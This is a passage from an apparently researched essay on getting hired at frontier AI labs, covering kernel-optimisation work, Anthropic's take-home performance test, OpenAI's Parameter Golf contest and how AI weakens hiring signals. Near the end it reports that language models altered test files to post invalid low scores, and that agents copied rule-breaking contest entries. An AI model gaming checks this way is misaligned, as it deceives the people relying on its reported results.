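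Douglas linked his last suggestion most directly to a job. He thought anyone who wrote an extremely efficient transformer (the standard design for language models) for Google's, Amazon's or NVIDIA's chips would have a "pretty high likelihood" of an offer. Few people can take charge of a model's speed from end to end. The work also teaches a good deal about model design, and one of Douglas's favourite thinkers on architecture at Anthropic had come to the field from programming GPU kernels.

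The standard for this work has risen since Boehm's guide. *Outperforming cuBLAS on H100*, a sequel by another programmer, reports that Boehm's algorithm reaches only 4% of cuBLAS's speed on NVIDIA's later H100 chip, which needs entirely different methods. Its final kernel reaches 107% on grids 4,096 numbers wide. For Blackwell, the next generation, JAX's *Writing high-performance matrix multiplication kernels for Blackwell* shows readers how to raise a kernel from 59.4% to 109.6% of cuBLAS's speed in six steps. It also warns them not to trust a speed test that leaves out how the input numbers were chosen.

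Specialists now look for smaller speedups. Hazy Research's *ThunderKittens 2.0* (2026), from a Stanford group, describes two instructions that make sure data has arrived before the chip uses it. They reduced throughput by 20 to 30 trillion operations per second, so the group asked whether its kernel needed them. Someone who repeated Boehm's exercise today would mostly show that they could follow a guide. To impress a specialist, they would probably need to work on newer hardware or on an operation that nobody has explained well.

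### The advice to students

When Patel asked in 2025 what students should do, Douglas advised them to prepare for a range of futures. He said AI was already giving people much more leverage, so students should ask what they would do with ten engineers, or a whole company, working for them. He thought they would still need technical depth and suggested studying biology, computer science and physics, which he said AI tutors had made easier to learn.

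Douglas acknowledged that AI might eventually outperform everyone at everything. He said that what a student had done wouldn't matter in that case, so students should plan for the futures in which their choices do matter. This reasoning is sound only if students give up nothing to prepare. A student who spends years on a degree that turns out to be useless has lost those years, and the more likely that outcome is, the more it should count in the decision.

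Bricken advised people to ignore sunk costs, both in daily work and in their careers. At work, he said, they should try giving AI their tedious tasks even if they already have a good way of doing them. On careers, he described trying to persuade a talented friend, who was interested in AI but had stayed in biology, that he could simply switch. He said nobody needs permission "from some abstract entity" to apply or contribute. He had made the point more bluntly in 2024, when he said that "the system is not your friend."

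The backgrounds of Anthropic's early staff support him. Jones surveyed 24 of its technical employees and found that 12 had PhDs, nine in physics, two in philosophy and one in biology. None had a PhD in machine learning, though the company hired two people who did soon afterwards. Jones called Anthropic unusual, and his survey covers only people it had already hired. Applicants also faced obstacles unrelated to confidence. At the time, Anthropic expected staff to spend at least a quarter of each month in San Francisco, which Jones admitted lost it some talent.

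Jones's recruiting post set a more modest standard than Douglas's. He said in 2021 that anyone who could write a substantial pull request (a proposed change to shared code) for a major machine-learning library should apply, as should anyone who could get there with a month or two of effort. A pull request was better evidence then that its author could code than it is now.

### Whether the labs' priorities serve safety

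People who follow this advice will work on what the labs want, which may speed up AI more than it makes AI safe. Faster code lets a lab train a stronger model on the same chips, and Anthropic's job advertisement *Performance Engineer, GPU* describes the work as helping to "push the frontiers" of large language models. Scaling laws for RL help labs plan bigger training runs, although they could also help outsiders forecast what is coming. Of the suggested problems, model diffing has the clearest safety use, because it could show what training has changed inside a model.

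Douglas has worked mainly on capabilities and told Patel in 2024 that he saw AI as one of the best chances of "a wonderful future". Patel worried that companies or governments with precise control over AI might make their own values permanent. Douglas said this danger was one of his strongest reasons for working on capabilities, because he thought the people then leading the field were extremely well-intentioned. He wanted labs to publish the principles they train their models to follow and let everyone comment.

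Douglas's argument depends on those people staying well-intentioned and ahead. It is also in tension with the advice to work in public, because a faster kernel posted online helps every developer who can use it, including those he would trust less.

Bricken argued that labs need interpretability to decide whether a powerful model is safe to release. He said he would want much more progress before approving a model several generations beyond those of 2024. A linear probe is simpler than dictionary learning, but researchers have to know what they are looking for, because they train a classifier to find one direction in a model's activations, such as the one for false statements. Dictionary learning finds many features first and labels them later, so it might reveal a form of deception that nobody had thought to test for. In 2025 he again asked for more people and said he didn't think there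 was much time.

Some critics advise people worried about AI not to join a frontier lab, even for this kind of work. They argue that the labs mainly produce more capable AI and that none has a workable plan for controlling systems smarter than people, so safety research inside a lab mostly helps the company justify or improve its next model. They also argue that new employees have little power to change a lab's course, and that pay and social pressure may change their views. They think anyone good enough to be hired could do useful research elsewhere or work on policy. If they are right, impressive public work is still valuable, but it would be better used to get a different job.

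Joe Carlsmith decided to join Anthropic after studying AI risk for almost seven years at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) said he would help design Claude's character and that he thought Anthropic probably did more good than harm, though he was less sure than he would have liked. A frontier company can set an example in testing for danger, share credible evidence of it, and support regulation, and he thought Anthropic was unusually likely to do these things. He weighed these benefits against Anthropic's part in speeding up the AI race.

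Carlsmith also argued that a person can do good at a company that does harm overall, so his decision didn't depend entirely on his view of Anthropic. He agreed with critics that slowing AI down was extremely important, but many plans for doing so are meant to buy time for safety research, which somebody has to do. He conceded that Anthropic might already employ too many of the people concerned about safety, and that he was adding to the problem.

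He also took the risk to his independence seriously. Anthropic agreed that he needed its approval only for public writing about his work there, and he planned to manage his finances so that he could leave. He recognised that informal pressure could still affect what he wrote. Some staff do speak out. Fortune (2026) reported that two current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with Jacob Coxon's September warning about AI's threat to humanity, though this doesn't show how many others keep quiet.

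Carlsmith's case is strongest for people who join a lab to work on safety. An engineer hired for writing a very fast kernel will probably work mostly on making models cheaper to train and run. To justify that work, the engineer would have to rely on Carlsmith's less certain claim that Anthropic does more good than harm, or share Douglas's trust in the people who run the labs.

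## What hiring tests, programmes and other recruiters show

Labs also hire people who have published nothing. The fullest record of this is the history of a test that Anthropic gives to applicants for performance engineering, the work of making models train and run faster on given hardware. Tristan Hume, the engineer who hired Bricken after their chance meeting, designed the test and described its history in *Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations* in January 2026.

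### A test for people without credentials

In November 2023 Anthropic was preparing Claude 3 Opus and buying far more computing hardware than before, but it had too few engineers who could make good use of the hardware. Hume asked people on Twitter to email the company. More promising candidates wrote in than the usual interviews could handle, so he spent two weeks writing a test they could do at home, in their own editor and with AI tools if they wanted.

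Candidates had four hours to make a slow program finish in fewer clock cycles on an imaginary chip, which Hume had simulated in Python. The program sends many inputs down a tree of numbers. At each step, according to *AgentDiscover* (2026), it scrambles the input together with the number at the current point in the tree and uses the result to choose the next branch. Hume left out deep learning because most good performance engineers hadn't worked on neural networks yet and could learn about them on the job.

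The slow program does one thing at a time, but the chip has separate units for loading, storing and arithmetic that can all work in the same cycle, and some of its instructions handle several numbers at once. Suppose a step consists of a load, a scramble and a choice of branch, each taking one cycle. Taking 256 inputs through the step one at a time requires 768 cycles. If the chip loads one input while it scrambles the one before and chooses a branch for the one before that, it needs only 258. If each instruction also handles eight inputs, there are 32 groups instead of 256 inputs, and the job takes 34 cycles. The real steps are longer and compete for the same units, so the hard part is finding a schedule that keeps the units busy.

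More than 1,000 people have completed the test, and dozens of them, somewhere between 2% and 10%, now work at Anthropic. One person in the first batch scored far above the rest. He started in February 2024 and soon found a way round a compiler bug that was blocking a launch. Hume found the test most useful for people whose CVs showed little experience, and several of the team's best engineers came straight from undergraduate study.

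Hume calls the test predictive, but he gives examples rather than comparing scores with later performance. Anthropic also can't know how well the people it turned down would have done. Even so, this is better evidence than any single hiring story, because about a thousand people attempted the same task and we know roughly how many were hired. The first applicants had to see Hume's tweet, but they didn't need to be known to anyone at Anthropic already. Boehm spent six weekends on his guide to matrix multiplication, which demonstrates much the same skill as the test.

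### When the models pass

By May 2025, more than half the candidates would have scored higher by giving the whole test to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Hume then tried an early version of Claude Opus 4, which did better than almost everyone had in four hours. Nobody could finish the problem in that time, so he started the new version where Opus 4 began to struggle. He also cut the limit to two hours because candidates were taking weeks to find a free half-day.

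The second version lasted several months. Claude Opus 4.5 reached the pass mark in under an hour, then stopped because it concluded, as most people do, that the chip's memory couldn't deliver data any faster. When Hume told it what score was possible, it found the trick that gets round the limit, and after two hours it had matched the best human result. The person who achieved that result had also relied heavily on Claude.

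Some colleagues wanted to ban AI from the test. Hume thought a ban would be hard to enforce, and he wanted candidates to work as they would on the job. Others proposed requiring applicants to beat Claude by a wide margin. But people spend about half of the two hours reading the problem, so anyone trying to steer Claude would always be catching up, and the best strategy might be to let it work alone.

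Hume based his first replacement test on a hard problem he had solved at work. The task was to rearrange data on a TPU without several reads colliding in the same part of memory. Claude Opus 4.5 avoided this by rearranging the whole computation instead, which hadn't occurred to him. He changed the rules to exclude that approach, but the model still solved the problem when given longer to think. Hume concluded that the problem was a bad choice because many engineers have struggled with such collisions and Claude had learned from their work.

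Hume then wrote a set of puzzles, inspired by Zachtronics' programming games, in which candidates try to write the shortest working program in a tiny, awkward instruction language. They get no debugging tools, so part of the test is deciding which ones are worth building. Early scores agreed well with the quality of candidates' past work. Hume still missed the old test. He wrote that it worked "because it resembled real work," while the new one works "because it simulates novel work."

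His reasoning implies that each good public guide to a technique makes the technique weaker evidence of skill for anyone who demonstrates it later, because the guide gives the next model more to learn from.

### Beating 1,487 cycles

Anthropic published the old test without its time limit and invited anyone who got below 1,487 cycles, Opus 4.5's best score at its launch, to send in their code and a CV. Hume wrote that the fastest human solution was still well ahead of Claude's best.

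The target of 1,487 cycles is demanding. The investment firm Paradigm now hosts a public leaderboard for the challenge. According to its *About the Anthropic Take-Home Challenge*, the program puts 256 inputs through 16 rounds, or 4,096 steps. The published starting code takes 147,734 cycles, about 36 per step. To reach the target, the code has to complete nearly three steps per cycle.

Many people managed it. Battistela explains in *Beating Claude at the Kernel Optimization Challenge* how he got down to 1,158 cycles, which put him only 32nd on a leaderboard at the time. Newer models managed it too. In *CORAL*, Qu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) let agents running Claude Opus 4.6 decide what to try, when to test it and what to write down for later. One agent got to 1,350 cycles after 56 scored attempts. Four agents that could read one another's notes and code reached 1,103, but needed 596 attempts.

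| Model | Conditions | Cycles | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Many hours | 2,164 | Hume |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Casual session, about equal to the best human in two hours | 1,790 | Hume |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 11.5 hours | 1,487 | Hume |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Many hours with improved software around the model | 1,363 | Hume |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Four agents sharing notes | 1,103 | Qu and colleagues |
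| Claude Opus 4.8 | One run of three hours | 1,378 | Paradigm |
| Claude Fable 5 | One run of four hours | 999 | Paradigm |

The conditions differ too much for a strict ranking. According to a copy of Anthropic's instructions, the company's own runs began from the two-hour test's code, which takes 18,532 cycles, so the outside runs had more cycles to cut. Paradigm warns that its figures come from single runs that others may not be able to repeat. But Fable 5 beat the threshold by a third in an afternoon, and an applicant could submit a score like that without understanding the chip.

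A low score may not be genuine. Every entry below 1,300 cycles on the first day was invalid because language models had altered the tests to make the problem easier, according to documentation hosted by Mintlify. Under its instructions, applicants should prove that they did not change the test files, and an explanation of their approach is a bonus. For a recruiter in late 2026, the explanation is probably more useful than the score.

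*Anthropics Compiler Challenge*, an engineer's commentary, identifies the main difficulty as choosing and scheduling instructions together. It describes the space of possible programs as vast and says that whichever person or system searches it best will win. Such a search suits a machine that can keep trying for hours. The company behind tinygrad, a machine-learning library, made a different offer based on the same challenge. According to the programmer Prithvish Baidya, it promised a job to anyone who beat tinygrad's 1,340 cycles with a "beautiful" improvement to the library itself. A good score isn't enough for that offer, because someone who knows the code has to read the change and want to keep it.

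### A contest with a thousand entrants

OpenAI tried something similar in spring 2026 with a contest called Parameter Golf. Entrants had to train the best small language model they could on a fixed collection of web text. The model and its training code had to fit in 16 megabytes, and training could take no more than ten minutes on eight NVIDIA H100 chips.

The size limit made compression important. If each of a model's weights takes 16 bits, 16 megabytes holds about eight million of them. At four bits each, it holds 32 million, but the weights are less precise, and entrants had to find out whether having more of them made up for that. The score was the average number of bits the model needed to encode each byte of text it hadn't seen. Uncompressed text takes eight, and OpenAI's baseline scored 1.22. The best score in a separate track for unusual ideas was 1.12.

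More than 1,000 people sent over 2,000 entries to the contest, according to OpenAI's *What Parameter Golf taught us*. The cloud company Runpod paid for $1 million of computing, so entrants didn't need to own the chips. The contest was open to adults in most countries where OpenAI sells its models, but not in Argentina or Brazil.

When the contest launched, The Decoder's *OpenAI turns model compression into a talent hunt* reported that OpenAI planned to hire a small group of junior researchers and might interview the top performers. In the contest's terms, however, OpenAI described the leaderboard as "for entertainment purposes only" and kept any job opportunities at its own discretion, whatever an entrant's rank. Afterwards it called the contest "a meaningful talent discovery surface" but didn't say how many people it had interviewed or hired. Even ten hires would be about 1% of participants.

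OpenAI thought the contest could reveal taste and persistence, and some entries support this. One entrant let the model keep learning while it was being scored. This was fair because the model had to predict each passage before training on it, and what it learned was discarded at the end of each document, so it never had access to an answer in advance. Another entrant found a way to store capital letters separately without losing any information. It takes some judgement to see that such an idea is useful and within the rules.

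Most entrants used coding agents, which made it harder to tell whose judgement an entry showed. Many entries were small changes to whatever was then in the lead. Agents also copied high-scoring ideas that broke the rules and then built on them. On some days hundreds of entries arrived, and OpenAI had to write a bot to select which ones a person should check. One entry that OpenAI singled out for praise combined two or three earlier improvements and then made a deeper model work with them. This took skill, but a recruiter who looked only at the final score would credit the entrant with other people's ideas. Entries were public and dated, so the recruiter could at least trace who submitted each idea first.

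### Getting as far as an interview

Vlad Feinberg, who leads an area of pre-training for Gemini at Google DeepMind, has made outsiders an unusually specific offer. He wrote a post on how to get a job at a frontier lab, partly in answer to gloomy predictions about AI and work, and discussed it in 2026 in The Peterman Post's *Google DeepMind Pre-Training Lead*. He sees "voracious demand" at all the labs for people who can write kernels and make models run faster, because whenever researchers change a model's design, someone has to make the new version efficient.

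He most wants evidence that a candidate has made something useful to other people. Candidates could speed up a freely available model, or improve vLLM or SGLang, two open-source programs that serve models to users. Much of that work involves queues, memory and sharing load between machines, which an ordinary backend engineer already understands. Feinberg said such a contribution would be "an extremely positive signal". Several small fixes may count for less than one substantial contribution. Interconnects' *Thoughts on the job market in the age of LLMs* criticises junior researchers who collect contributions to many projects before showing depth in any.

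Feinberg also promised an interview to anyone able to work in New York who completed a set of exercises. They had to handwrite detailed answers to the problems in the scaling book, an online textbook Douglas co-wrote on running large models across many chips, and send a video of themselves doing it. They also had to build a transformer.

The book's kind of arithmetic shows, for example, whether a chip spends its time calculating or waiting for memory. Suppose a chip can do 900 trillion operations and read 3 trillion bytes a second, which is 300 operations for every byte it reads. A 16-bit weight takes up two bytes, and each token uses it for one multiplication and one addition. Processing B tokens together therefore takes 2B operations for every two bytes, or B per byte. With fewer than 300 tokens, the chip's arithmetic units sit idle part of the time. Storing the weights in four bits lowers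 the threshold to 75, provided the arithmetic runs at the same speed.

Feinberg remembered Douglas using this sort of reasoning at Google. He was considering pipelining, in which each chip handles different layers of the model and passes its results on. Douglas told Feinberg that it wouldn't speed up the reading of a prompt, because arithmetic was already the limit. Feinberg tested it, found that Douglas was right, and dropped it. Geng Yan, who was on Feinberg's team, later revived it for models made of many experts, which lose time sending tokens between chips. It sped those models up a great deal and helped make the design of Gemini 2.0 practical.

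The first response to Feinberg's offer came within about a week. By the time of the interview, a couple of people had sent in the exercises and were going through DeepMind's interviews, but he didn't say whether any had been hired. He warned that he could take on only a limited number of people, but offered to refer others to colleagues who were hiring. The exercises test effort and basic knowledge, and candidates send them privately to one manager, so they support the advice to do impressive work more than the advice to do it in public.

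He also described a route for people already at a large company. Nate Lintz worked on Google Search and became the person who helped that division use Gemini well, then moved to Feinberg's team. Douglas's collaborator Enrique had also moved from search to Gemini.

Silvia Sapora's job search shows how much luck still matters, even for a candidate with strong conventional credentials. By the end of a PhD in machine learning, Sapora had four papers as first or joint first author at leading conferences, an internship at Apple and earlier experience as an engineer at Meta. In *ML Job Interviews*, Sapora (2026) reports offers from DeepMind, Meta, Cohere and others. But Sapora also applied to Waymo, the self-driving car company, every six months and never got a reply, although others in the same research group did.

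Referrals had mixed results. Sapora applied for three roles at DeepMind and got interviews for one of the two with a referral and for the one without. Anthropic didn't respond until a former colleague who had joined the company referred Sapora, and by then it was too late to finish the process before DeepMind's offer expired. Sapora also emailed the hiring manager for one DeepMind role, who was pleased and replied. But Sapora got an interview for another role without sending the email its hiring manager had asked for. These cases are too few to estimate the value of a referral, though the Anthropic one suggests that an application can sit unread until somebody inside points to it.

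By Sapora's rough estimate, candidates need three first-author papers and at least one internship or job in industry before top labs reply regularly. That takes much longer than writing a good blog post. But once the interviews begin, more papers don't help, and interviewers often don't look at the CV. Candidates face three to eight technical interviews, and may have to write attention from scratch or find the bug in a training program. Sapora knew very impressive researchers who failed because they hadn't practised.

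### What AI has done to the evidence

A piece of work helps a recruiter only if good candidates are much more likely to produce it than weak ones. Suppose 50 of 1,000 applicants are excellent. If 40 of those and 38 of the other 950 can write a fast kernel, about half the people with fast kernels are excellent. Now suppose an AI agent enables all 50 to write one, along with 570 of the others. Only 8% of the people with fast kernels are then excellent, so the recruiter learns much less from each kernel, even if the kernels are better than before.

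Written applications have the same weakness. Sapora begs applicants not to let a chatbot write their cover letters, though asking one to polish a draft is fine. Sapora also suggests emailing directly to explain what attracts them to a particular team. An applicant can use a chatbot to fake enthusiasm, but would find it harder to fake detailed knowledge of the team's work through a long conversation.

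Hume says his team's engineers still have plenty to do, but they now spend more of their time on difficult debugging, designing systems, analysing performance, working out how to check that a system is correct, and simplifying Claude's code. Recruiters might also look for these skills, though Hume finds them hard to test objectively without a lot of time or shared background.

A long public project can supply some of both, especially if its author records what went wrong, as Douglas and Boehm did. An agent could invent such a record for a finished project, but it would have more trouble inventing the maintainers who argued over a change and accepted it, or the users who depend on it. Their judgement is also public, and a recruiter can ask them about the work.

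Interviews can still check who understands the work, at least when someone watches the candidate answer. In 2023 Hume wrote a live interview question meant to require more reasoning than knowledge. Claude 3 Opus solved the first part and Claude 3.5 Sonnet the second. Anthropic was still using the question in January 2026 because its other live questions were no harder for Claude.
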